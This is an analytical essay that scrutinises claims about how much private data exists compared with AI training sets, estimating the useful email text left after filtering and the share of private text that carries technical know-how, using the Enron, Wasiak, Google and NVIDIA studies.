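AI developers train on comparatively little data. Epoch AI tracks 952 models with a known or estimated training set size, and the largest set found among them was 180 terabytes, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. That would fit on a few dozen consumer hard disks. Some developers keep their numbers secret, but training on 10 to 100 times more data would take 10 to 100 times more computing power, and the leading labs seem to use about as many chips as their claimed datasets require. By comparison, people, companies and governments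 have digitised 180 to 200 zettabytes of data.

The case also rests on the quality of private data. Trask and Strahm list health records, financial transactions, sensor readings and unpublished research data. Organisations use this data to make decisions, so they have a reason to keep it accurate that nobody has for a random web page. Even a small fraction of it could therefore be very valuable.

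Owners don't share private data because a buyer gets a copy, which they can pass on or use to compete with the seller, and the data's price falls. Trask and Strahm propose "attribution-based control", which would let owners decide which of a model's predictions their data supports and charge for each use. They want the US government to fund its development, as it funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

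### Checking the numbers

Dividing 180 zettabytes by 180 terabytes gives a billion, not a million. Trask and Strahm use "a million" in the title and "a billion" for the comparison with GPT-4 and several other models. They may have chosen the smaller number out of caution, but they don't explain it.

The estimate of the training set's size is slightly off, but not in a way that matters. It counts Behemoth's 30 trillion tokens at 6 bytes each, or 180 terabytes. The usual 4 bytes would give about 120 terabytes and make the ratio of private data to training data larger. On the other hand, Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion tokens, or 240 terabytes at 6 bytes each, which would make the ratio smaller.

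The 180-zettabyte figure is a much bigger problem. It probably comes from IDC's DataSphere, which is a total for one year and includes data that nobody keeps. This was clearer in an older version of the statistic. *What's Happening to Databases?* (Olson, 2012), a slide deck by the head of the database company Cloudera, cited IDC for 1.8 zettabytes "created in 2011", doubling every two years. Trask and Strahm repeat the doubling but describe the total as what the world "has digitized", which suggests that all the data has accumulated. The title of a Cybersecurity Ventures page they link to puts the data stored worldwide at 200 zettabytes by 2025, but IDC's figures imply a storage capacity of about 16 zettabytes that year.

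IDC expected the world to be storing 8.9 zettabytes of data in 2024. Another year of growth at the same rate would bring that to about 11 zettabytes in 2025, or 60 million times the training set. Part of that is backups and other copies, but we can't correct for them with IDC's estimate that one-tenth of data is original, because that estimate applies to the data created or copied each year, not to data in storage.

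Trask and Strahm also call the whole 180 zettabytes "private data", although it includes every public video that people stream.

The largest correction comes from counting only text on both sides, which lowers the ratio from 60 million to somewhere in the tens. The 180 terabytes is all text, but Educating Silicon estimates that text is only about a millionth of what the world stores.

### Could a tiny useful share be enough?

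Trask and Strahm could reply that models can learn from more than text, and that only a tiny share of such a large pool has to be useful. The table shows how many 180-terabyte training sets a given share would fill.

| Useful share | Of 180 ZB generated in a year | Of 11 ZB in storage |
|---|---|---|
| One byte in a thousand | 1 million | 60,000 |
| One byte in a million | 1,000 | 60 |
| One byte in a billion | 1 | 0.06 |

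So the "million" in the title would be right if a thousandth of a year's data were useful and somebody had kept it.

The first half of the reply is clearly true. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on the Protein Data Bank. According to FAS, a US science policy organisation, the database contains the results of more than 200,000 experiments that thousands of researchers carried out over 50 years. IBM has built models that forecast electricity demand from past readings, and others that work with climate and satellite data.

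But AlphaFold2 doesn't fit well with an argument about volume. The Protein Data Bank is public, and it was useful because scientists had standardised and carefully checked a fairly small number of results. If a small, clean dataset can matter this much, the number of bytes is a poor measure of what private data is worth.

To support a ratio in the thousands or millions, someone would have to show that models keep improving as they get more of this data. Researchers could train a model on 1% of a hospital's records, then on 10%, then on all of them, and test each version on patients from a different hospital. If the model stopped improving after the first 1%, the other 99% of the bytes shouldn't count as unused training data. I would guess that models would keep improving for longer on health records than on a retailer's order rows, but Trask and Strahm cite no such measurements.

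The value of private data depends on what it is used for. A model trained on card payments may get better at spotting fraud without getting better at writing or reasoning. Trask and Strahm call the data valuable "for specialized AI applications", which is plausible, but they also expect it to lead to the next general leap in AI, and that claim needs much more evidence.

The quality of the data also varies. Basar (2025) reports in *JPMorganChase Makes Data "AI Ready"* that the bank's chief data officer wants to stop relying on people to fix its data and expects this to take years. The bank evidently cares about accuracy, as Trask and Strahm would predict, but its data still needs a lot of repair.

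### JPMorgan's 150 petabytes

In June 2024, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, made a similar comparison using a single company. He told the podcast 20VC that JPMorgan had 150 petabytes of internal data, while OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on less than one petabyte. His remark appears in Deciphr AI's *Why Data Not Compute is the Bottleneck to Foundation Model Performance*, a set of automated notes on the interview. Scale AI produces training data for AI labs and helps companies use their own data.

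The 150-petabyte figure seems to be much older than the interview. Computerworld reported the same number from a talk by JPMorgan's Larry Feinsmith at the Hadoop World conference, which SiliconANGLE (2011) dates to November 2011. Feinsmith was describing 30,000 databases and a system for keeping web logs, transactions and social media data. The bank may not have had that much data, because IT World Canada's *Hadoop ready for corporate IT, execs say* gives the figure as "online storage", which could mean capacity rather than data stored.

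A newer figure was available by the time Wang spoke. Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase* (2023), which reports on another talk by Feinsmith, gives 500 petabytes. Basar adds that more than an exabyte moves across the bank every day, including voice and video. That is more than twice the 500 petabytes, so the data moving through the bank in a year would be hundreds of times the amount it stores.

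Very little of this can be text that employees wrote. Constellation Research puts the bank's workforce at more than 290,000 people. At the middle rate of 330,000 tokens per office worker per year, they would write about 96 billion tokens a year, or 480 billion in five years. That would be 4% of GPT-4's training set, which had about 13 trillion tokens, whereas Wang's comparison suggests that the bank's data is at least 150 times the size of that set. Even ten years of writing at the high rate of 1.3 million tokens per worker per year would produce less than a third as much text as GPT-4's set.

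Recorded phone calls could add more text than typing does. If 30,000 employees each spent four hours a working day on calls, the transcripts would contain about 300 billion tokens a year. Those inputs are guesses. With them, ten years of calls would amount to only about a quarter of GPT-4's training data.

Wang was more careful three months later in George and Wang (2024), *Unlocking AI's Future*. The investor David George half-remembered the figure as 15 petabytes and asked whether it was overrated. Wang answered that a lot of the data was probably not very relevant, but that some was "hyper-valuable". His example was past conversations between a bank and its customers, because the web has very little text that could teach a model to manage someone's wealth. This is a better argument for the value of private data than its volume, and it doesn't depend on the petabyte figure.

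### IBM's 99%

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said at the company's Think conference in May 2025 that "99% of all enterprise data has been untouched by AI", as ITPro reported. He used the number to argue that companies need smaller models tailored to their own data, and IBM sells such models.

The claim goes back at least to the previous year's conference, where IBM's research director, Darío Gil, assumed for the sake of argument that all public data had made its way into AI models. He said of the enterprise share, "I would say tiny—not even 1%," and cited no study. IBM Research's *The future of AI is open* (2024) reported this as an estimate, and a year later Krishna presented it as a fact.

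The meaning also changed. Gil was talking about data inside foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. "Untouched by AI" is a much stronger claim, and probably false for a company like JPMorgan, which had 300 AI uses in production by 2023. A day after Krishna's speech, IBM's *The boldest ideas from the Think stage* (McConnon, Nicoud and Brodsky, 2025) returned to the narrower claim that less than 1% of enterprise data feeds large language models.

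In bytes, the narrower version is almost certainly true, but it would be true even if developers trained only on company documents. Enterprises generated about 155 zettabytes in 2025 by IDC's figures, and a 180-terabyte training set is about a billionth of that. The same goes for the estimate in OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data. A percentage of enterprise text would be more informative, but IBM doesn't seem to have published one.

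### The 80% rule

People often estimate how much of a company's data is text by using the rule that 80% of enterprise data is "unstructured". The investment bank Merrill Lynch wrote in 1998 that some estimates ran as high as 80%, but it is unclear whose estimates those were.

In *Deconstructing a Content Management Urban Legend*, Mancini, a former president of the information management trade association AIIM, traced the rule to a 1998 report by the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand but couldn't find a copy. He offered a free AIIM membership to anyone who could, and nobody claimed it. He then asked 500 senior executives for their best guess, and the average was 63%.

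An earlier survey, TDWI's *Unstructured Data* (2007), gave a lower number. Data managers estimated that 31% of their organisations' data was unstructured and another 22% semi-structured, such as web feeds. TDWI acknowledged that the respondents mostly worked with databases, which may have biased their answers. Both surveys relied on guesses instead of measuring the stored data.

Some experts found the rule believable anyway. Grimes (2005) called it "plausible" in *Structure, Models and Meaning*, and Vinson (2008), in *How much structure do you carry*, read a later article by Grimes as showing that it was roughly correct. Companies that sell tools for unstructured data have since raised the number. Olson's slides put the unstructured share of all data created in 2011 at "more than 90%", and Box, in *90% of your data is unstructured*, applies the 90% figure to its customers' files. Both cite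 IDC.

Even if one of these percentages is right, we can't work out from it how much text a company has. Grimes included audio and images, and Mancini's question mentioned jpegs, but in the version Vinson quotes, the 80% is "primarily text". Suppose a company has 1 terabyte of databases, 1 terabyte of documents and 8 terabytes of security footage. Its data is 90% unstructured, but only 10% is documents, and most of the bytes in those documents may be formatting and pictures.

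### The comparison in tokens

Measuring both private data and training data in tokens avoids most of these problems. The estimates for email, instant messages, closed platforms, and companies' documents and chat add up to roughly 2,000 trillion to 11,000 trillion tokens. That is about 70 to 370 times Behemoth's 30 trillion training tokens, although the private estimates don't account for the cleaning that developers apply to web text.

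A million times 30 trillion tokens would be nearly four times Educating Silicon's estimate for every word that humans have ever spoken.

Even 70 times is a lot, and it supports a weaker version of Trask and Strahm's claim, that most of the text people have written and kept is unavailable to AI developers. But this private text is spread across billions of people and millions of organisations, and few of them hold much individually. Matching Behemoth's training set would take five years of typing by the staff of more than sixty employers the size of JPMorgan.

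## How much is left once copies, automatic messages and low-value text are removed?

Villalobos and colleagues discard 60% to 90% of deduplicated web text as too poor to train on, but they apply no quality filter to their totals for private text. Comparing the two therefore overstates the size of private text relative to the web. The mismatch is worst for chat, because both worldwide estimates of email already leave out most duplicates.

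In *EnronQA*, Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025) filtered private text much as developers filter the web. They wanted clean emails as a source of test questions for AI search systems, so they adapted common web filters and applied them to the Enron collection.

| Step | Emails left | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 517,401 | 100% |
| Remove near-identical emails | 228,098 | 44% |
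| Remove emails that another email quotes in full | 192,759 | 37% |
| Remove very short, very long or garbled emails | 103,513 | 20% |
| Remove non-English, obscene or abusive emails | 102,603 | 20% |

The quality filter, which removed emails shorter than 50 words or longer than 1,000, kept 54% of the emails left after deduplication, compared with 10% to 40% for web text. The share of tokens kept could be higher or lower than 54%, because the filter removed both very short and very long emails.

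### Copies

An email from one person to another typically ends up in at least three folders, according to EnronData's *Deduplication and Attachment Stripping*, so the number of copies in a collection depends a lot on how the mailboxes were exported. In *An Email Attachment is Worth a Thousand Words, or Is It?*, Tsipenyuk and Crowcroft (2017) found 242,944 distinct texts among the 517,424 messages in their copy of the standard Enron collection, so 53% were exact copies. Another release of Enron's mail has more than twice as many messages (1,234,387) but almost the same number of distinct texts (242,800), so 80% of its messages are copies.

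Email software can create many of these copies. For *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, Klimt and Yang (2004) deleted folders such as "all_documents", which the software had apparently generated and which often repeated emails from other folders. This cut the collection from 619,446 messages to 200,399. The mailbox of Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, still had 1,124 nearly identical messages demanding that he donate his proceeds from selling Enron stock.

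Lawyers who search company archives for evidence also have to handle copies. Relativity, which makes software for this work, says the standard method is to compute a short code, or hash, from each document and hide any document whose code matches an earlier one. Changing a single character changes the code, so the method misses near copies. This matters little for Enron's email, where removing near copies left only 6% fewer emails than removing just those with identical text.

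Copies probably make up a larger share of a whole company's email than of the standard Enron collection. That collection covers about 150 of Enron's thousands of employees, so a message sent to fifty colleagues might appear in it only once or twice.

### Quoted replies and signatures

Most email services paste the original message below a reply. Yahoo Mail does this unless the user deletes the text, according to *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015). Suppose two people exchange four emails and write 50 new words in each. With the quoted text, the emails contain 50, 100, 150 and 200 words, or 500 in total, but only 200 of those words are new. If each email in a thread of n adds the same number of words, the new share is 2/(n + 1), which falls as the thread gets longer.

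We can use this formula to estimate how much of the Enron text is new. Klimt and Yang found that 62% of the messages belonged to threads, which had a median length of two messages and an average of 4.1. If every reply quoted the whole thread, about 57% of the text would be new. This estimate excludes the 6% of threads with more than ten messages, some of which, like the one in Lay's mailbox, are not really conversations.

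Mailing-list emails contain more repeated text than Enron emails. In *Multilingual Email Zoning*, Jardim, Rei and Almeida (2021) labelled every line of 625 mailing-list emails in Portuguese, Spanish and French. Quotations made up 46% to 59% of the lines, and new paragraphs 16% to 28%. In the Portuguese emails, signatures took up almost as many lines as new paragraphs. Jardim and colleagues say that Enron emails have more new text than quotations, which fits the estimate of 57%.

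Quotations used to be difficult to remove from email. In old internet discussion groups, a program could find over 95% of quoted lines by looking for a ">" at the start. *Segmenting Email Message Text into Zones* (Lampert, Dale and Paris, 2009) found that the same rule caught fewer than 10% of quoted lines in Enron's email, because Outlook and other programs mark quotations differently. Jardim and colleagues' software labels 99% of Enron lines correctly when it only has to distinguish two kinds of text, so developers could now remove most quotations automatically.

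### Automatic messages

Companies' computers send most of the email that consumers receive. *How Many Folders Do You Really Need?* (Grbovic, Halawi and colleagues, 2014) studied more than 500 billion messages that Yahoo users received over six months and found that 90% were machine-generated messages other than spam. In a later random sample of Yahoo mail, *Classifying Emails into Human vs Machine Category* (Kang, Shang and Langlois, 2021) found that people had written 5% and machines 67%. The other 28% could not be classified, so the human share was between 5% and 33%.

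People probably wrote more than 5% of stored email, because they delete a lot of automatic mail. Among messages that users had opened and kept, Kang and colleagues classified 27% as human and 24% as unknown. Among those that users deleted without opening, less than 2% were human. Applying the 5% figure to saved email would therefore remove too much.

Newer data also show that people write only a small part of email traffic. Hostinger's *Our one-billion-email analysis will make you think differently about your inbox* covers messages handled by the web-hosting company in January 2026. Its filters blocked 56% of them. Personal email accounts and low-volume senders, the two groups most likely to be people writing their own messages, accounted for about 13% of all messages and 30% of those that got through. Hostinger looked at technical data about senders and did not read the messages, so the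 30% includes some automatic ones, such as order confirmations from small shops.

Work email is different, and Grbovic and colleagues warn against applying their results to it. *Learning to Ignore* (2020) reports that people at one university received an average of 153 emails a week from within the organisation, of which only 30 were mass emails or newsletters. The other 80% were not bulk mail, although some may have been automatic notices. Bulk mail could make up more than 20% of the text, since newsletters contained an average of 8.5 separate items each.

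Some automatic messages matter a lot to their recipients. Maarek's *When Machines Dominate Humans* gives flight itineraries and invoices as examples. But a language model trained on a thousand itineraries from the same airline will learn very little from one more.

### Versions of documents and what companies say they store

Copies of documents add up quickly because documents are long. An employee who saves ten drafts of a 2,000-word report stores about 20,000 words, most of them repeated. Emailing the final version to five colleagues adds another 10,000, and a nightly backup may copy everything again. Tsipenyuk and Crowcroft report that attachments took up 91% of the space in the average Enron mailbox and that 95% of those attachments were documents.

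The estimate of enterprise text based on what each office worker writes avoids most of this problem because it counts each document once. But an estimate based on the size of a company's disks has to remove drafts and backups, and good measurements of how much text those contain are hard to find.

Surveys of companies are an unreliable guide to how much of their data is low-value. Veritas's *Global Databerg Report* (2016) reported that 52% of stored data was "dark", meaning that nobody had identified its value, 33% was redundant, obsolete or trivial, and only 15% was critical to the business. These figures are IT managers' estimates of their own organisations' data, and managers can't know how much of the dark data is worthless if nobody has looked at it. Veritas also sold data-management software, so it benefited if customers thought they had data to clean up.

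*Rethink Data* (2020), a report by the disk maker Seagate based on an IDC survey, found that businesses use only 32% of the data available to them. This figure is also self-reported, and unused data can still be useful. For example, a factory might have ten years of detailed repair reports that nobody has opened since the repairs. Both surveys also cover data in every format, so neither percentage measures how much of a company's text is worth keeping.

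### Text written by AI

AI has started to write a noticeable part of what people send and store. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used changes in word frequencies to estimate how much. It estimated that by late 2024, AI had written or substantially modified about 18% of the text in consumer complaints about financial companies and up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases. Complaints and press releases are more formal than most emails, and people probably use AI less for a two-line reply to a colleague. But AI use has grown a lot since 2024.

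An email archive contains a smaller share of AI-written text than new email does. If AI wrote a fifth of the email text of the last three years and almost none before that, it wrote about 12% of a five-year archive. The AI-written share is probably rising faster in private code, judging by how much new code on GitHub is now drafted by AI agents.

It is less clear whether developers should remove AI-written text. Someone might type "tell the client we're a week late, be nice" into a chatbot and send the polite 150-word email it writes, which contains hardly more information than the nine-word instruction. Villalobos and colleagues cite studies in which models trained repeatedly on AI output became more uniform and lost information about human writing. They also cite good results in areas such as programming, where a computer can check the output. AI-written code that passes its tests may therefore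 be worth keeping, but AI-written email probably adds little.

### From 1,000 trillion tokens of email to about 20 trillion

Suppose a collection of mailboxes contains 1,000 trillion tokens of uncleaned email text, excluding attachments. This table applies the filters in turn.

| What the filter removes | Share kept (low, middle, high) | Trillion tokens left (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20%, 45%, 50% | 200, 450, 500 |
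| Automatic messages | 10%, 40%, 80% | 20, 180, 400 |
| Quoted replies, signatures and boilerplate | 20%, 50%, 70% | 4, 90, 280 |
| AI-written text | 75%, 90%, 95% | 3, 81, 266 |
| Low-value text | 10%, 25%, 50% | 0.3, 20, 133 |

The shares for copies come from the versions of the Enron collection. For automatic messages, the low case follows the Yahoo studies of all incoming mail, the middle case follows the messages that Yahoo users kept, and the high case follows the university figure. The range for quotations runs from the figure for mailing lists to the figure for threads with only two messages. The range for low-value text combines Epoch AI's web filter with the filter Ryan and colleagues used. The shares for AI-written text are guesses based on the calculation for a five-year archive.

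In the middle case, 2% of the original text remains. The extreme cases are unlikely because they require every filter to be at the same end of its range. If the errors in the five steps are independent, a range of roughly 3 trillion to 60 trillion tokens is more realistic. The middle result may be somewhat low, since removing copies also removes many newsletters, which leaves fewer automatic messages for the next filter to remove.

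Applying this 2% to the published totals for email would remove some text twice. Educating Silicon's estimate of 1,200 trillion tokens already excludes spam and recipients' copies, and it assumes an average of 50 words per email, which probably includes little quoted text. AI-written text should also be a minor part of the estimate, which dates from 2024. If a quarter of the total is worth keeping, 300 trillion tokens remain. If 60% of the total is still automatic messages, and a quarter of the rest is worth keeping, 120 trillion remain.

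By Epoch AI's inputs, the cleaned web has roughly 100 trillion tokens, so filtered email would be one to three times as large. Before quality filtering, email was about 2.4 times as large as the web. Filtering both email and the web therefore doesn't change the comparison much, provided that the email total already excludes copies. Starting from the raw size of mailboxes would overstate the useful text about fiftyfold.

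### What the filters throw away

The quality filter is the hardest one to justify. Ryan and colleagues removed every email shorter than 50 words, the average email length assumed in both worldwide estimates. The same rule would remove nearly all chat messages, which average about six words. But if a developer first joined each day's messages into one document, many of the same words would pass, so the amount of "high-quality" chat depends partly on how the developer splits it into documents.

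Short messages can also be useful in context. A model learns very little from "Fine, but check with Maria first" alone, but together with the request, Maria's objection and the revised document, the message shows how a decision was made. Developers want this kind of record when they buy the archives of failed startups, and removing near copies and short replies could destroy it. Even the ten drafts of a report might be worth keeping if the changes between them show how an expert fixed the mistakes.

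Ryan and colleagues' work gives some evidence that ordinary emails contain information that models lack. Their software produced 528,304 questions from 103,638 Enron emails, about five per email, and AI systems that couldn't look up the emails answered fewer than 5% correctly. On other popular tests of this kind, models can score above 60% without looking anything up. But the Enron score is low largely because the software rejected questions that two AI models could answer without the email. Many of the answers, such as the time of a meeting, are probably also of little use outside the company.

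Ryan and colleagues also trained models to memorise facts from the emails. These models did about as well as a model given all the facts along with the question, but finding the relevant email and showing it to the model worked better than either. For facts like these, a company may get more from its archive by letting a model search it than by training a model on it.

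## What fraction of private text carries technical know-how?

Nobody has measured what fraction of private text would help someone design, make, run or repair something, though several groups have sorted office email by subject and a few companies have disclosed how much engineering text they collected to train their own models. Wasiak, Hicks and colleagues noted in *Engineering work and email* that people say engineering email holds a lot of valuable information, but that nobody had yet assessed it. Based on indirect evidence, a share between 0.1% and 1% is plausible, but the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

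### A definition that someone could test

Technical know-how means written knowledge of how to design, make, run or repair something, specific enough to act on. To test a passage, we could show it to someone who does the same kind of work at another company and ask whether they could use it. Here are three messages that people at a plastics factory might write:

| Message | Could an outside engineer act on it? |
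|---|---|
| "Lunch at 12:30 on Thursday? The Thai place has reopened." | No |
| "Mould 7 is two weeks late. The revised part arrives Friday and testing starts Monday." | No, although it is about technical work |
| "The silver streaks on the nylon housings came from damp pellets. The dryer's filter was clogged. We cleaned it, dried the pellets at 80°C for six hours, and the streaks went away." | Yes, it gives a fault, a cause and the settings that fixed it |

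Studies that label email by subject would usually put a fault report that carries know-how in the same category as a status note that doesn't, so their figures for technical email overstate the amount of know-how. Counting whole messages also overstates it, because the fault report might be three sentences in a long email about staffing. It would be better to count only the tokens in passages that carry know-how.

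Source code is hard to classify. A program is a set of instructions for doing something, but many programs only move data between two of a company's own systems and would be useless elsewhere. Counting code separately from prose is therefore clearer.

Measuring this fraction would require a large sample. If 0.1% of emails contain know-how, someone would have to read about 100,000 to find 100 examples. At five minutes per email, the time taken in the most relevant study so far, that would take over 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A language model could now do most of this reading, but getting permission to use a representative sample of the world's private text would be much harder.

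### What the labelled office emails are about

The largest labelling project for Enron's email had no technical category. In *Towards the Orwellian Nightmare* (Jabbari, Allison and colleagues, 2006), four people sorted about 12,500 emails and classified 83% as business and 17% as personal. About a third of the emails were "core business", such as strategy, regulation and trading, and another third were routine administration, such as scheduling meetings or IT notices. A report on a faulty pipeline valve would presumably have counted as core business, along with thousands of emails about electricity prices.

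*SARA* (McKechnie and McDonald, 2024) describes a smaller set of 1,702 Enron emails that students at Berkeley labelled using 53 categories. The categories cover each email's genre, its emotional tone, including shame and worry, and any forwarded material. At least two students read each email, and 211 emails fell into the two personal categories. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) uses these labels for privacy research, to test search engines that should keep personal emails out of their results.

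The most detailed list of subjects is in *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set* (Berry, Browne and Signer, 2007). Two people sorted 4,936 emails from 2001 into 32 topics, including California's energy crisis, the investigations into Enron, its online trading platform, its competitors and fantasy football. *The Deep Latent Position Topic Model for Clustering and Representation of Networks* (2023) used software to sort Enron's email automatically and found a similar mix of topics. There were ten, mostly about finance, law, energy supply and office matters. One was infrastructure projects, which might include some engineering.

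These results suggest that the Enron collection contains little know-how, but they are weaker evidence about companies in general, because most of the mailboxes belonged to senior managers and the engineers who kept the pipelines running are barely represented.

Email from Avocado, the anonymous IT company, should have a larger technical share. In *Work Hard, Play Hard*, Alkhereyf and Rambow (2017) had two students label 5,280 of the company's emails, and 91.4% were business. But the labels only separated business from personal email, so messages about a software bug and an unpaid invoice would both count as business.

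They also labelled Enron emails, including 3,222 that Jabbari and colleagues had already labelled. The two projects disagreed on 11% of these. Some emails are ambiguous, such as an invitation to a company picnic, but an error rate near 11% would make it impossible to measure a share of 1%. Anyone counting know-how would need a much clearer rule and have to check the positive cases carefully.

### Email from an engineering project

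The best evidence comes from a doctoral thesis in mechanical engineering, *A Content Based Approach for Investigating the Role and Use of Email* (Wasiak, 2010). Wasiak studied about 16,000 emails from a project to design power and control systems for six large industrial products. The emails covered four years and came from 650 people at the company, its customer and its suppliers. Wasiak and another researcher labelled every twentieth email, 800 in all, by topic and purpose. An email could have several of each.

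| Label | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| Administration | 25% |
| A feature of the product | 16% |
| The product's specification | 4% |
| Materials | 3% |
| Manufacturing the product | 1% |
| Exploring a problem | 18% |
| Proposing a solution | 9% |
| Making a decision | 1% |

More than a third of the emails discussed the product, and 23% discussed nothing else. The others were mainly about running the project: deliveries, plans, costs and meetings. Few of the emails discussed manufacturing, partly because the company bought many of its components from suppliers, who would have discussed how to make them in their own email.

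Wasiak also reports how often each combination of topic and purpose occurred, and the relevant combinations show that about 15% of the emails discussed the product and helped to solve a problem. This is probably too high as an estimate of know-how, because it includes emails that explore a problem by asking what might have caused a fault. Proposed solutions are closer to the definition of know-how, and they appear in 9% of emails. About half of the problem-solving emails concerned the product. If the same is true of proposed solutions, roughly 5% of all the emails may have proposed a solution to a technical problem.

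The share of tokens could be lower still, because the median email was between 240 and 359 words long and a proposed fix may take up only two sentences. Wasiak found that email supported the design work, but little of the work took place in the emails. The company kept its drawings and software in separate databases.

### What companies collect to train their own models

Google has disclosed a larger collection than any other company. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Gemini that Google trained on about a trillion tokens of internal data, which is as much text as all academic articles ever published.

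Google's current code can account for only a small part of the trillion tokens. Kini and colleagues put it at "billions of lines", which at 10 tokens per line would be 20 billion to 90 billion tokens. Most of the collection must therefore be other records, earlier versions, or the same material in several formats. The trillion tokens may also include some of the general training data that Google mixed in to keep the model from losing earlier capabilities.

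Kini and colleagues give a sample breakdown that they say is only illustrative: 25% new code, 23% timelines of engineers' work, 22% problems paired with their fixes, 20% proposed changes to code, and 5% performance data. The remaining 5% is documentation, design documents, and internal questions and answers, which would be 50 billion tokens if the real mix is similar.

Many of these records show what an engineer did about a problem. One dataset combines a piece of code, a colleague's comment on it and the corrected code. Another pairs error messages with the changes that fixed them, using logs from the editing software to find when each program stopped failing. Google got millions of examples this way without asking anyone to write an explanation.

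In September 2025, Google tested the model with 29,000 developers, who didn't know whether they were using it or the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro or Flash. With the internal model, developers needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation, and the share of accepted code that survived into the final version was 17% higher. The gains on Google's internal benchmarks were 4% to 5%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, the internal model scored 16% lower than the original.

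Other recent collections are much smaller or contain less private text. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes an industrial purchasing model trained on about 40 billion tokens from that field. About 25 billion came from the open web, 5 billion from archives of technical documents and standards, and 10 billion from a trading platform's own records. Those records are transactions, catalogue descriptions and buyers' questions, so most of them probably wouldn't count as know-how. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) reports that another large technology company trained its own coding model from scratch, which more than 100,000 of the company's developers now use.

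### NVIDIA's 23 billion tokens

An older paper, *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023), gives the most detailed breakdown. It reports that the chip designer NVIDIA gathered 23.1 billion tokens of internal text about designing chips.

| Source | Tokens collected | Share | Tokens used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design source files | 11.9 billion | 52% | 5.9 billion |
| Documentation | 4.5 billion | 19% | 8.2 billion |
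| Bug reports | 2.4 billion | 10% | 2.4 billion |
| Verification files, which test the designs | 2.3 billion | 10% | 2.5 billion |
| Other | 2.0 billion | 9% | 2.9 billion |
| Total | 23.1 billion | 100% | 21.9 billion |

NVIDIA used only about half of the design files but repeated the documentation several times, because the team thought the model would learn more from prose. The team filtered the collection lightly because it believed most internal data was high quality.

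NVIDIA then further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on this text and a small amount of public data. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that the largest version answered correctly before and after this training, with OpenAI's GPT-4 for comparison.

| Subject | Llama 2 | After NVIDIA's training | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's own designs | 52% | 77% | 58% |
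| Scripts for design tools | 65% | 74% | 77% |
| Bug reports | 57% | 66% | 63% |
| General circuit design | 67% | 72% | 79% |

The internal text helped most with questions about NVIDIA itself. On general circuit design, GPT-4 was well ahead without training on any of it. The model trained on the internal text had its largest lead in writing scripts for NVIDIA's in-house design tool. GPT-4 and the ordinary Llama 2 got almost none of these right because they had no access to the names of the tool's functions. GPT-4 was the best of the three at summarising long bug reports, which takes little specialist knowledge.

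We can use the size of NVIDIA's collection to check the estimates for the whole world. Forty-three companies with as much chip-design text as NVIDIA would have 1 trillion tokens between them, and about 2,200 would have 50 trillion. There are certainly more than forty-three large engineering companies, so a world total of at least 1 trillion tokens is easy to believe. However, much of NVIDIA's collection would fail the test. Bug reports contain many messages like "any news on this?", and a design file may be hard to use without the rest of the design.

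### An estimate from who does the writing

Another approach is to estimate how many office workers have technical jobs and how much of their writing is know-how. This table applies three sets of assumptions to the middle estimate of 1,500 trillion tokens for enterprise text.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers in research, engineering or technical trades | 5% | 10% | 20% |
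| Know-how as a share of what they write | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Know-how as a share of enterprise text | 0.05% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Tokens of know-how | 0.75 trillion | 7.5 trillion | 45 trillion |

The first row is a guess. The middle and high values in the second row come from Wasiak's project, and the low value allows for emails in which only a fifth of the text is useful. The table assumes that people in technical jobs write as much as everyone else. The middle result is 0.15% of all private text if the total is 5,000 trillion tokens.

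The estimate could be too low because it is based on email. Engineers put their most useful writing into repair tickets, test reports and manuals, where the share of know-how is probably far above 5%. People outside technical jobs also write down technical know-how. A salesperson might forward a customer's detailed description of why a pump keeps failing, and a machine operator with no office job might write the factory's best instructions for restarting a production line.

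It could also be too high. Many people in technical trades write little. An electrician may record a day's work as "replaced breaker, tested OK". Senior engineers often spend their time on budgets and schedules, and in Wasiak's project most of the company's engineers and managers wrote more about the project than about the product. The 5% also counts every proposed solution, including bad ones and ones too vague for an outsider to use.

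### Compared with articles, patents and public code

Even a tiny share of private text would be large compared with what engineers and scientists have published. Suppose private text totals 1,000 trillion to 5,000 trillion tokens. This range is somewhat below the combined estimates for email, messages, closed platforms and company documents, to allow for some cleaning.

| Private text | Know-how at 0.1% | Know-how at 1% |
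|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 5,000 trillion tokens | 5 trillion | 50 trillion |

The blog Educating Silicon estimates that all academic articles contain about 1 trillion tokens, patents 0.2 trillion and public code 0.8 trillion. For articles, it multiplies about 180 million publications by an average of 4,500 words. For patents, it starts from 13 million granted patents and 7.7 million applications. Modern applications average about 12,000 words, but the blog lowers the total because older patents were shorter and many applications later became patents.

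The three sources total 2 trillion tokens. If 0.1% of private text carries technical know-how, that text would be 0.5 to 2.5 times the size of the three sources combined. If 1% does, it would be 5 to 25 times the size.

This comparison leaves out a lot of published technical writing, including textbooks, manuals and online forums. Educating Silicon puts all the books ever published at 21 trillion tokens. If a tenth of those are technical, they would double the published total. Using Microsoft's count of 7.4 trillion tokens for public code would raise that total to 8.6 trillion without the books. Private know-how would then be smaller than the published total if it makes up 0.1% of private text.

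The two figures are also measured differently. The private figure includes only passages that someone could act on, while the published figure includes every literature review and legal phrase in a patent. Applying the same test to both would shrink the published figure, perhaps by a lot.

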